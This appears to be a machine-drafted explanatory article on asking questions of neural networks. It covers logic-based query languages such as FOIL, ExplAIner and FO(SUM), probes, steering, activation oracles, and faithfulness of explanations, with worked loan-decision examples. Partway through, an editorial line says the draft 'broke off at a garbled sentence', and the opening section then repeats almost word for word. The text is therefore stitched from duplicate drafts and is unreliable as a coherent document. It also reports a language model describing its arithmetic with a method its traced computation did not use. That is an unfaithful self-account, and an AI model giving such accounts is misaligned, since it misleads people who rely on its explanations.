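# Asking questions of neural networks: query interfaces, reasoning over internal representations, and the reliability of the answers

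## What it means to query a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which training sets from examples. People normally use a network by supplying an input and reading the output. To query a network is to ask about the network itself, such as which parts of the input determined an output, whether any small change to the input could flip a decision, or what a chatbot has inferred about the person typing to it. The network being queried is the target model, and a query interface is anything that takes in a question about the target model and returns an answer based on its behaviour, weights or internal state.

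*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) uses a table of employees and salaries to explain the difference between running a network and querying it. One can look up Anne's salary, or ask how many people earn less than Anne or whether any two employees earn the same. Running a network is like looking up Anne's salary, which reveals little about the company's pay as a whole. A network is harder to query than a table because the millions or billions of numbers that training produces have no labels, so even a simple question needs a method for getting from those numbers to an answer.

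### The parts of a network

The simplest networks arrange their units, called neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and usually replaces a negative result with zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₖ computes

ReLU(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

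A neural network's weights and biases stay the same from one input to the next, but its neurons' values change. An activation is the list of values that the network computes at one layer while it processes one input.

A bank might decide on loans with a toy network whose two inputs are the applicant's income x and a number p that is 1 for addresses in one postcode and 0 for all others. A single hidden neuron computes ReLU(1 + 0·x − 1·p), the output neuron copies that value, and the bank lends if it exceeds 0.5. Anyone can see from the weights that income plays no part in the decision, but nobody can find such facts by inspecting the weights of a network of realistic size.

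The language models behind chatbots are mostly transformers. A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it outputs one new token at a time. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. One part of the layer (attention) brings in information from other tokens, and another part (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

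new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Each layer adds its output to the vector it receives, so the vector halfway through the network is the sum of the original token's vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Someone who reads that vector may be detecting the input word or a result the network has computed, and it takes some work to tell which.

A probe is one of the standard tools for working with activations. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, trained to predict a property from an activation, such as whether a film review is positive. If the probe predicts well on new texts, the activation contains information about that property.

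Single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret individually. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation vector as the sum of a few learned features, chosen from a dictionary that has many more features than the vector has dimensions. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts that activate it.

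Steering changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations while it runs. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. Steering can give evidence about causes because it changes the activations, whereas probes and sparse autoencoders only read them.

### Four choices that define an interface

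Query interfaces differ in what the question is about, what language it is in, who or what produces the answer, and what would make the answer true.

A question may concern the target model's input-output behaviour, its weights, or its activations on one input. Grohe and colleagues give a formula of the behavioural sort for a function F with three inputs:

for all b′, |F(a, b, c) − F(a, b′, c)| < ε.

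Replacing b with any other value changes the output by less than ε, so the second input hardly matters in this case. One can check this without knowing what is inside F. Other questions require that knowledge, such as whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons, or which hidden neurons one could delete without changing the output by more than ε.

An engineer can change the weights of the bank's network without changing its behaviour. Suppose she adds two hidden neurons that both compute ReLU(x), where x is the applicant's income, and the output neuron adds one and subtracts the other. The two cancel, so every applicant gets the same score and every question about behaviour has the same answer. However, the answer to whether any non-zero weight carries income into the network changes from no to yes. Grohe and colleagues call a query model-agnostic if it returns the same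 result on any two networks that compute the same function, so the question about income's weights is not model-agnostic.

Questions about activations are narrower because they concern a single run. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of taking vectors from layer 18 of a model that has just processed a film review, passing them to a second language model, and asking it whether the review is positive.

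Queries to a neural network can be written in a formal language or an ordinary one. In *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, Grohe (2026) argues for a flexible formal language in which users can write and refine their own questions, instead of choosing from a fixed set of explanation types. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) treats the many existing explanation methods as separate queries that lack a common language. For example, one method finds a counterfactual, a nearby input that would have received a different decision, and another computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs.

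At the other extreme, *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks, "Why do you think that?" This question is much easier to ask than a formula is to write, but it is ambiguous. The doctor might want to know which symptoms counted, why the system passed over another condition, or what internal steps led to the output. Someone writing a formula has to choose between these meanings beforehand, but the interpretation of an ordinary question depends on the interface, and the doctor may never learn which one was used.

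The answer may come from an algorithm that evaluates a formula, a probe, a second language model, a program that runs experiments, or the target model. These sources fail in different ways. A correct exact algorithm may take too long to finish, but it will not return a false answer. A language model will produce fluent text in response to almost any question, whether or not the activations determine the answer.

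People most easily overlook the choice of what would make an answer true. The rules of the logic decide this for a formula, but no such rule exists for an open-ended question about an activation, so researchers have to supply a substitute. One example is LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended natural-language questions about activations. As Barez and colleagues describe the original training method, a language model writes an instruction (to show a moment of triumphant hubris, for instance) along with a question and answer about it. The target model processes the instruction, and a second model learns to give the prepared answer from the target's activations. "Correct" here therefore means agreeing with what a language model wrote about the prompt. That is a reasonable stand-in, but the prepared answer would be the same even if the target model had ignored the instruction entirely.

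### Faithful and plausible answers

Suppose the bank's network turns down an applicant with a modest income because of their postcode, but the explanation that comes with the decision cites income. That explanation is false, because the applicant would still be refused with ten times the income but would get the loan with an address elsewhere. The applicant and the loan officer will probably accept it anyway.

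The explanation is plausible but unfaithful, in the terms of *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. An explanation that sounded wrong would at least make the judge suspicious.

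Real models produce such explanations too. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. By tracing its internal features, they found two parallel computations. One estimated the sum at around 92, and the other determined that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95. When they asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

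Faithfulness is hard to test. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation looks right, since people who could judge that would not need the explanation. They also rule out measuring whether explanations help users do better at their task. A tool could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the tool highlighted words, and their decisions would improve, though the highlights reveal nothing about how the model works.

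Barez proposes judging explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. An interface that helps a doctor catch more errors is useful, but its explanations could still be false. Barez's other criterion is that a correction aimed at the supposed cause of an error should fix the error. This seems to be stronger evidence in principle, because it is difficult to achieve by accident.

The draft above broke off at a garbled sentence. The complete section below replaces it.

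## What it means to query a neural network

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which are set from examples during training. People normally use a network by giving it an input and reading the output. Querying a network means asking about the network itself, such as which parts of the input determined an output, whether any small change to the input could flip a decision, or what a chatbot has inferred about the person typing to it. The network being queried is called the target model. A query interface is anything that takes such a question and returns an answer based on the target model's behaviour, weights or internal state.

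*Query languages for neural networks* (Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche, 2024) uses a table of employees and salaries to explain the difference between running a network and querying it. Running a network is like looking up Anne's salary, which reveals little about pay across the company. Querying it is like asking how many people earn less than Anne, or whether any two employees earn the same. A network is harder to query than a table because training produces millions or billions of unlabelled numbers, so even a simple question needs a method for deriving an answer from them.

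### The parts of a network

The simplest networks arrange their units, or neurons, in layers. Each neuron takes the numbers coming from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products together with a constant of its own (the bias), and usually replaces a negative result with zero. In symbols, a neuron with inputs x₁ to xₖ computes

ReLU(b + w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ), where ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

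The weights and biases stay the same from one input to the next, but the neurons' values change. An activation is the list of values that a network computes at one layer while it processes one input.

A toy network that a bank might use to decide on loans has two inputs, the applicant's income x and a number p that is 1 for addresses in one postcode and 0 for all others. A single hidden neuron computes ReLU(1 + 0·x − 1·p), the output neuron copies that value, and the bank lends if it exceeds 0.5. The weight on x is 0, so anyone can see that income plays no part in the decision, but nobody can find such facts just by looking at the weights of a network of realistic size.

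The language models behind chatbots are mostly transformers. A transformer works on text in the form of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it outputs one new token at a time. For each token it keeps a running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. One part of the layer (attention) brings in information from other tokens, and another part (the multi-layer perceptron, or MLP) processes each token's vector separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, leaving out some rescaling, as

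new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output.

Because each layer only adds to the vector it receives, the vector halfway through the network is the sum of the original token's vector and everything earlier layers have added. Information read from that vector may reflect the input word or a result the network has computed, and it takes some work to tell which.

A probe is one of a few standard tools for working with activations. It is a small classifier, often just a weighted sum, that researchers train to predict a property of a text from an activation, such as whether a film review is positive. If the probe does well on new texts, the activation probably contains information about that property.

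A single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things, so it is hard to interpret on its own. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that approximates an activation vector as the sum of a few learned features, drawn from a dictionary with many more features than the vector has dimensions. A person or a language model then labels each feature by looking at the texts on which it is active.

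Steering means adding a vector to a model's activations while it runs to change its behaviour. For example, researchers have found a direction in the residual stream that makes a language model more or less likely to refuse requests. Steering can give evidence about causes because it changes the activations, while probes and sparse autoencoders only observe them.

### Four choices that define an interface

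Query interfaces differ in what the question is about, what language it is in, who or what produces the answer, and what would make the answer true.

A question may concern the target model's input-output behaviour, its weights, or its activations on one input. Grohe, Steegmans and Van den Bussche give a formula about behaviour for a function F with three inputs:

for all b′, |F(a, b, c) − F(a, b′, c)| < ε.

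Replacing b with any value changes the output by less than ε, so the second input hardly matters in this case. The formula doesn't refer to anything inside F. Other questions must refer to F's internal structure, such as whether the first hidden layer has more than a million neurons, or which hidden neurons one could delete without changing the output by more than ε.

A network's weights can change without changing its behaviour. Suppose an engineer adds two hidden neurons to the bank's network that both compute ReLU(x), where x is the applicant's income, and the output neuron adds one and subtracts the other. Every applicant still gets the same score, so every question about behaviour has the same answer. But the answer to whether any non-zero weight carries income into the network changes from no to yes. Grohe and colleagues call a query model-agnostic if it returns the same result on any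 two networks that compute the same function, so the question about income's weights is not model-agnostic.

Questions about activations are narrower because they concern a single run. In an example from *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025), a model processes a film review, and a second language model is then given the vectors from the first model's layer 18 and asked whether the sentiment is positive.

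Queries can be written in a formal language or in ordinary language. Grohe (2026), in *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models*, argues for a flexible formal language in which users can write their own questions and refine them as they go, instead of choosing from a fixed set of explanation types. *Recursive querying of neural networks via weighted structures* (2026) treats these explanation types as separate queries that lack a common language. For example, one method finds a counterfactual, a nearby input that would have received a different decision, and another computes Shapley values, which divide the credit for an output among the inputs.

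At the other extreme, Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, imagines a family doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis and asks, "Why do you think that?" This question is much easier to ask than a formula is to write, but it is ambiguous. The doctor might want to know which symptoms affected the diagnosis, why the system didn't choose another condition, or what internal steps led to the output. Writing a formula requires choosing between these meanings beforehand, whereas the answer to an ordinary question depends on how the interface interprets it, which the doctor may never learn.

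The answer may come from an algorithm that evaluates a formula, a probe, a second language model, a program that runs experiments, or the target model. These sources fail in different ways. An exact algorithm may take too long to finish, but if it is correct, it will not return a false answer. A language model will answer almost any question fluently, whether or not the activations determine the answer.

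Of the four choices, the standard for a true answer is the easiest to overlook. If the query is a formula, the rules of the logic determine whether an answer is true. Open-ended questions about activations have no such rules, so researchers have to supply a substitute. One example is LatentQA, the task of answering open-ended natural-language questions about activations. In the original training method, as Barez and colleagues describe it, a language model writes an instruction (to show a moment of triumphant hubris, for instance) along with a question and answer about it. The target model processes the instruction, and a second model learns to give the prepared answer from the target's activations. An answer therefore counts as correct if it agrees with what a language model wrote about the prompt. This is a reasonable substitute, but the prepared answer would be the same even if the target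 model had ignored the instruction entirely.

### Faithful and plausible answers

Suppose the bank's network rejects a loan applicant because of their postcode, but the explanation that comes with the decision cites income. The applicant's income is modest, so the applicant and the loan officer will probably both accept the explanation. But the network would still reject the same person with ten times the income, and would approve them if they lived in a different postcode.

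That explanation is plausible but unfaithful, in the terms of Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In their example, a judge sees a prediction of reoffending and takes the accompanying explanation for the model's real reasoning. The judge would be suspicious of an explanation that sounded wrong.

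A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to add 36 and 59. They traced the model's internal features and found two parallel computations. One estimated the sum at roughly 92, and the other determined that it must end in 5 because the two numbers end in 6 and 9. Together these give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens.

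Testing for faithfulness is hard. Jacovi and Goldberg rule out asking people whether an explanation looks right, since people who could judge that would not need the explanation. They also rule out measuring whether users do better at their task. A tool could highlight random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would find the meaningful words more convincing and make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the model works.

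This is a problem for Barez's proposal to judge explanations by whether they help experts catch errors. An interface that helps a doctor catch more errors is useful, but its explanations could still be false. Barez also asks that a correction aimed at the supposed cause fix the error. That is better evidence that the explanation is true, because a wrong account of the cause would seldom lead to the right correction.

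It is also unclear what a faithful explanation should be faithful to. Jacovi and Goldberg find that some tests of faithfulness assume that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The bank's two networks are a counterexample, because their predictions match even though one doesn't use income and the other feeds it in and cancels it out. The difference doesn't matter to the applicant, for whom "it was the postcode" is the right answer either way. It should matter to an engineer about to retrain the second network, since a small change to one of the cancelling weights would let income affect the score.

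No measure of faithfulness is generally accepted. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) called evaluating faithfulness an open problem, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still does, noting that researchers rely on proxies whose results can vary across tasks and models. Jacovi and Goldberg expected this difficulty because an explanation simplifies and so will be wrong somewhere. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is, and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful.

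### Three questions about one prompt

Lindsey, Gurnee and their colleagues also gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completed with "Austin". One could ask which city the prompt mentions, which state the model has inferred, or what caused it to output "Austin", and each question requires different evidence.

The city is in the prompt, so anyone can check the answer by reading it. If a tool recovers "Dallas" from the activations, that shows only that it can recover the input.

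The researchers found features for Texas active inside the model, although the word appears nowhere in the prompt. People hope to learn this sort of thing by examining a model's internal state. But a second language model given only the fact that the prompt mentioned Dallas could also answer "Texas" from general knowledge, without using the activations. Researchers use the term privileged information for information that can be obtained from the target model's internal state but not from its input text or outputs, and Texas hardly qualifies in this example.

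A network may contain information that it does not use, so finding information in its activations does not show that the information caused the output. Barez and colleagues note that an activation can hold leftovers from earlier processing that no later layer uses, and a probe could read these perfectly. To test whether the Texas features affected the output, Lindsey and colleagues ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas and noted which features stood for California. Then, on the Dallas prompt, they suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model output "Sacramento". Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, which fits a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin.

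The swap identifies only part of the cause. The researchers report that a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operates alongside the two-step route, and that their tracing method gives them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they try. But only an intervention like the swap can show that the model's computation went through Texas. An interface could answer "because Dallas is in Texas" using an atlas instead of the model's computation.

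### Five views on getting an answer worth trusting

Researchers who work on formal query languages want to define the question in logic and compute the answer exactly, so that no one can dispute what the answer means or whether it is right.

Others would build networks that people can question, for example by forcing the computation through a layer of concepts named in advance.

A third group leaves the network unchanged and trains a second model, called a verbalizer, to read the network's activations and answer questions in ordinary language. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues trained their verbalizers, called Activation Oracles, on varied data so that users could ask almost anything.

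Some researchers prefer to have a program or an AI agent run experiments on the target model and report the results, because they think an answer should rest on a test that others can repeat.

And some would ask the model itself, in the hope that it has access to its own workings that no outside observer can match.

They disagree on four factual questions. The first is whether the answers come from the target model's internal state or from the input text and general knowledge. The second is how often the answers are false, and whether a user could tell. The third is whether the answers describe something the network uses, and the fourth is whether the people and auditing agents who rely on them reach correct conclusions. Success on one of these does not guarantee success on the next. An answer can come from the activations and be true, yet describe information that has no effect on the output.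 A perfectly faithful answer can list so many features that the doctor who asked for it draws the wrong conclusion.

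## Queries with exact answers: logic and database languages

The family doctor's question, "Why do you think that?", is ambiguous. Researchers who work on formal query languages start from this problem. They argue that one must define what a question means before choosing a method to answer it, because otherwise nobody can tell whether the answer is correct.

*Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) criticises explanations that lack such a definition. Popular methods score or highlight parts of the input but guarantee nothing about how those parts affect the output. Marques-Silva cites an explanation that fits both a declined loan application and an approved one, so the declined applicant would learn very little from it about why the bank turned her down.

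Failures of this kind are common, at least with images. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2025) tested Anchors and SIS, two sampling methods that pick out a set of pixels that should determine a classification on their own. For 100 images from each of three datasets, the study checked whether the chosen pixels still determined the classification when the other pixels changed slightly. The highest success rate was 25%, for Anchors on handwritten digits. SIS failed on every image from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs.

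The other main argument is Grohe's case for a flexible language. Arenas, Baez and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Symbolic Languages for Model Interpretability*, point out that no single kind of explanation suits every user, and that a combination is often the most informative. They give the example of databases, where a user describes the rows they want in SQL, the standard database language, and the system determines how to find them.

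### One neuron, fully explained

Suppose a bank decides on loans with a single neuron that has three yes-or-no inputs: a is 1 if the applicant has a stable job, b is 1 if they own a house, and c is 1 if they have repaid an earlier loan. The neuron outputs 1, and the bank lends, when

2a + b + c ≥ 3.

An applicant with all three, written (1,1,1), scores 4 and gets the loan. Applicants with (1,1,0) or (1,0,1) score 3 and also get the loan. The other five combinations score 2 or less.

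*EXPLAINER* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms needed to ask why a model gave a particular output. A partial instance is an input with some features left undefined, such as (1,1,⊥), where ⊥ marks an undefined feature. Its completions are the full inputs made by filling the gaps, here (1,1,0) and (1,1,1). A partial instance e is subsumed by e′, written e ⊆ e′, if e′ has the same value as e for every feature that e defines, so (1,⊥,⊥) ⊆ (1,1,⊥). The predicate AllPos(e) is true if the model outputs 1 on every completion of e, and AllNeg(e) is true if it outputs 0 on every completion. For the neuron, AllPos holds for (1,1,⊥), but neither predicate holds for (⊥,1,1), because the neuron outputs 1 on (1,1,1) and 0 on (0,1,1).

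An abductive explanation answers the question "Why?". It is a set of features whose values guarantee the output whatever the other features are, and removing any feature from the set breaks that guarantee. For the applicant (1,1,1), both {a,b} and {a,c} qualify. The set {b,c} does not, because without a stable job the score falls to 2. The set {a} also fails, because (1,0,0) scores 2. The bank could therefore truthfully tell her that she got the loan because she has a stable job and owns a house.

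A feature is necessary if it appears in every abductive explanation and relevant if it appears in at least one. The job is necessary, while the house and the repaid loan are only relevant.

Contrastive explanations answer "Why not?" by identifying what would have to differ for the decision to change. Arenas and colleagues record the part of the input that stays fixed, which should be as large as possible. One contrastive explanation is (⊥,1,1), since the decision can change with b and c fixed. Another is (1,⊥,⊥), because an applicant who keeps her job but has neither a house nor a repaid loan is refused. The minimum change required is the closest input with a different output, which is (0,1,1), one flip away. The maximum change allowed is the furthest input with the same output, which is (1,1,0) or (1,0,1). These are also only one flip away, so this applicant's approval is fairly fragile.

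The two kinds of explanation constrain each other. Changing the features in {a} or {b,c} can flip the decision, and each of these sets shares at least one feature with each of the sets that guarantee it, {a,b} and {a,c}. They must overlap because a change that left every feature in a guaranteeing set untouched could not alter the output. Researchers have used such relationships to compute one kind of explanation from the other.

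Exactness has a drawback even here, because the guarantee also covers applicants who may not exist. Suppose everyone with a stable job also owns a house or has repaid a loan. A stable job would then be enough in practice, but {a} would still not count as an explanation, because (1,0,0) remains a possible input to the neuron. Marques-Silva lists several attempts to restrict the definitions to realistic inputs.

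### FOIL and its two limits

In 2021 Arenas and colleagues proposed FOIL (first-order interpretability logic) as a common language for such questions. It has the usual logical words ("and", "or", "not", "there is", "for all") and only two predicates of its own. Pos(x) means that x is a full input that the model accepts, and x ⊆ y means that x is subsumed by y. A formula can refer to the model's decisions but not to its weights.

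In their example, a bank's model has seven yes-or-no features, and someone wants to know whether it would ever lend to a married person without children. The formula is

there is an x such that Pos(x) and (⊥,⊥,⊥,⊥,0,1,⊥) ⊆ x,

where the fifth feature stands for having children and the sixth for being married. FOIL has no separate command for abductive explanations, but a user can build one. AllPos comes first:

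AllPos(x) := for all y, if x ⊆ y and y has no gaps, then Pos(y).

AllNeg is defined similarly. A partial instance y is sufficient for an accepted input x if y ⊆ x and AllPos(y). It is an abductive explanation if it is sufficient and no smaller part of it is.

Evaluating AllPos on a single neuron takes one calculation, which fills each gap with the least favourable value (0 where the weight is positive, 1 where it is negative) and checks the score. For (1,1,⊥), setting c to 0 gives a score of 3, so every completion passes. Arenas and colleagues proved that a useful part of FOIL is easy to evaluate on single neurons for similar reasons. The same part is hard to evaluate on decision trees, which test one feature of the input at a time until they reach an output, even though many people consider them the easiest models to understand.

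In the 2026 paper, Arenas and colleagues prove two limits of FOIL, both of which apply even to decision trees.

FOIL cannot express whether an abductive explanation is a shortest one. No feature can be removed from an abductive explanation, but another may have fewer features, and users will often want the one with the fewest. For example, a tree might accept an input if its first n features are all 1 or its last p features are all 1. The input with 1 everywhere then has exactly two abductive explanations, the first block and the last block, and the last block is a shortest explanation only if p is at most n. But each FOIL formula has a fixed number of nested quantifiers ("there is" and "for all"), so it cannot distinguish a block of p features from one of p + 1 once the blocks are long enough. For such blocks, the formula gives the same result when p = n and when p = n + 1, even though the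 last block is a shortest explanation only in the first case.

The other limit is computational. Researchers often measure a query's difficulty by how many calls it would require to a SAT solver, a program that decides whether some assignment of true and false makes a logical formula true. They use this measure because modern solvers routinely handle formulas with millions of variables, according to Marques-Silva, even though no known algorithm solves this problem in polynomial time (time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size) in every case.

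Some FOIL queries are too hard even by this measure. A query can ask whether there is a way to set some features such that, for all settings of some others, there is a setting of the rest that leads to acceptance. Each switch between "there is" and "for all" can make the problem harder, and the polynomial hierarchy ranks problems by the number of switches. Arenas and colleagues show that for every level of this hierarchy, some fixed FOIL formula is at least that hard to evaluate on decision trees. Unless the levels turn out to be equivalent, which most theorists doubt, some FOIL queries can't be answered with any polynomial number of solver calls.

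### ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL

Arenas and colleagues published two replacements in July 2026. The first, ExplAIner, adds one relation and takes away some freedom. The new relation compares partial instances by how many features they define, so a user can now ask for a shortest explanation:

y is sufficient for x, and no z that defines fewer features than y is sufficient for x.

In return, the language forbids the unlimited switching between "there is" and "for all" that made FOIL so hard. A user can write "there is" freely, but inside such a formula "for all" can range only over single features. The user can then negate the finished formulas or join them with "and" and "or". The language can still express every kind of explanation in the neuron example.

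The main result is that a fixed ExplAIner query needs a fixed number of calls to a SAT solver, however large the model is, although the individual calls get bigger with the model. This holds for any type of model on which AllPos and AllNeg take polynomial time to decide, including decision trees and some more general kinds of logical circuit.

ExplAIner can check a proposed answer, such as whether {a,b} is a shortest explanation, but in general it does not offer an efficient way to find one. Opt-FOIL adds this ability. The user writes a condition and an order of preference, and the system returns an answer that satisfies the condition, where no other such answer is preferred to it. For the neuron, the condition would be sufficiency, with fewer features preferred. The system can find the minimum size by asking a solver whether a sufficient set of at most two features exists (yes) and then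 whether one of at most one feature exists (no). Reversing the preference gives queries such as the maximum change allowed. The number of solver calls now grows with the model, but only polynomially, under the same condition on AllPos and AllNeg.

A user could write a circular preference, with x better than y and y better than x. Opt-FOIL has to exclude such preferences, and the researchers prove that an algorithm can always tell whether a formula defines a legitimate order. Their bound on the running time is enormous, but it depends only on the length of the formula, not on the model.

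### Black-box and white-box languages

FOIL and its successors allow only yes-or-no inputs, while real networks take numbers. Grohe and colleagues compare two languages for networks that compute with real numbers. Both can express much of what people want to know about a network's behaviour, but they use different information.

The black-box language is first-order logic over the real numbers, with a symbol F for the function that the network computes. Quantifiers range over all real numbers. Suppose a bank refuses an applicant with input a, and it lends only when the output exceeds 0.9. The nearest input x that would have succeeded is one that satisfies

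F(x) > 0.9 and, for all y, if F(y) > 0.9 then d(x,a) ≤ d(y,a),

where d measures the distance between two inputs.

The white-box language, FO(SUM), treats the network as a graph. The neurons are the nodes, and each connection has a weight. Quantifiers range only over neurons, but formulas can add up values across them, much as an SQL query can add up a column. FO(SUM) has no symbol for the network's function, so a query has to compute the output from the weights. For a network with one input and one hidden layer, the following query asks whether the output is positive when the input is v:

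0 < b(out) + Σₓ w(x,out) · ReLU(w(in,x) · v + b(x)).

The sum runs over the hidden neurons x, w is the weight of a connection, and b is a neuron's bias. A user can ask whether the network's output on this input depends on a neuron z by comparing the results with and without z in the sum. The black-box language cannot express this query.

In general, each language can express some queries that the other cannot. The main theorem, which Grohe and colleagues presented at a database theory conference in 2025, applies to networks that use ReLU neurons and have a fixed number of inputs and layers. For these networks, the white-box language, FO(SUM), can express every yes-or-no black-box query that uses only linear arithmetic. This includes the counterfactual query above if d is the sum of the absolute differences or the largest of them. The converse is false, because FO(SUM) can express whether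 a one-input network's output averages exactly zero between 0 and 1, and the black-box language cannot, even with multiplication.

The theorem fails if the number of layers is unknown. FO(SUM) cannot repeat a step until the output layer is reached, so a formula for three layers gives the wrong result on a network with four. Without a limit on depth, FO(SUM) cannot express any non-trivial question about a network's behaviour alone, including whether F(0) = 0.

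The proof relies on a ReLU network being made up of flat pieces. With one input and one hidden layer, the slope can change only where a hidden neuron switches on or off. A neuron with weight w and bias b switches at −b/w. There are finitely many such points, and each belongs to a neuron, so a formula can describe all the pieces by quantifying over neurons rather than over the real numbers. With several inputs, the points become planes that cut the space into cells, and the formula quantifies over cells.

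A large number of inputs is a problem for this construction because it removes one dimension at a time and intersects every pair of planes each time. Ten planes can give 45 intersections, which can give 990 at the next step and 489,555 at the one after. This growth doesn't matter for a theorem about what a language can express, but it rules out a direct implementation for queries about an image with hundreds of pixels. Grohe and colleagues leave open how useful white-box queries will be in practice, and they suggest that a database system could compute the cells in advance as an index.

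### SQL queries on a network in training

Systems that store a network's state in a database are older than this theory. DeepBase, which Sellam and colleagues presented in 2019, let users inspect trained networks with declarative queries over their learned representations. In *Inspecting Neural Networks with Queries*, Paul, Quadir and colleagues call DeepBase the closest earlier work to their 2026 prototype for inspecting a network while it trains.

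The prototype keeps overhead low by storing very little. At each recorded step, it saves the biases, the predictions, and one bit per neuron and data point for whether the neuron fired, but not the weights. On three public datasets, the transfer to the database added between 16% and 22% to the training time. On the largest, a set of 494,021 network traffic records, it added 208 seconds to 1,329 seconds of training.

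An analyst can then ask in ordinary SQL which neurons keep switching between firing and not firing on the same data point, or which ones fire when the network makes a mistake. The researchers report that more than 91% of the 224 hidden neurons "oscillated" on a dataset of adult incomes, which they take as a sign that the network had not settled.

The queries, which are printed in full, use "oscillated" in two different senses. In one query, it describes a neuron whose state flips from one training step to the next. In another, which groups neurons by bias, it describes any neuron that fires on between 10% and 90% of the data at a single step. The second sense would include a neuron that responds steadily to half of the applicants, even though a hidden neuron normally fires on some inputs and not others. The 91% figure appears to come from the second query, since in one of its four groups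 8.93% of the neurons were inactive and the rest were "oscillating". If so, the figure is not evidence that training had failed to settle.

The query about mistakes has a similar gap. It lists neurons in the last hidden layer that fire on more than half of the misclassified cases, so it would also list a neuron that fires on every case. The database computes all of these answers correctly. Errors arise when someone describes the results in English, and the precise definition of each query allows others to find these errors. Paul and colleagues say they have not yet tested whether acting on the answers improves training.

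### What happens with larger networks

The results for ExplAIner and Opt-FOIL assume that AllPos and AllNeg are easy to decide, but for neural networks in general they are not. Each input to a single neuron has a fixed least favourable value. In a network, however, raising an input may strengthen both a hidden neuron that favours acceptance and one that opposes it, so the least favourable value depends on all the other inputs. Deciding whether some completion changes the output is NP-complete, which makes it as hard as SAT. A query for a short explanation must then search over sets of features and, for each set, over completions that might break the guarantee.

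The standard algorithm starts with all the features and tries to remove them one at a time. For the neuron and the input (1,1,1), it first tests a and keeps it because b and c alone are not enough. It then drops b, keeps c, and returns {a,c}. If it had tested c before b, it would have returned {a,b}. The algorithm needs one check per feature, which means only three checks here but many for an image.

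Bassan and colleagues measured how long these checks take. With the standard algorithm, explanations took an average of 208 seconds for a handwritten digit and six and a half hours for a photograph of a traffic sign. Their own method merges neurons that behave alike into a smaller network, which outputs a range that always contains the original's output. A set of pixels that guarantees the answer for the smaller network also guarantees it for the original. If the smaller network is too coarse to settle a check, the method splits some of the merged neurons and repeats the check. The method cut the average for traffic signs to just under three hours.

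These times are for a weaker guarantee than the one in the neuron example, where the features outside the explanation could take any value. For image networks, researchers usually let each remaining pixel change only slightly. Suppose a, b and c in the neuron example could be any real numbers within 0.05 of their value of 1. The neuron's score could not fall below 4 − 0.05 × (2 + 1 + 1) = 3.8, so the applicant would always get the loan and the minimal explanation would be the empty set. An explanation of this kind shows which pixels, when held fixed, protect the classification against small changes in the others. This is useful, but it isn't what most people want to know when they ask why a network classified an image as a 7.

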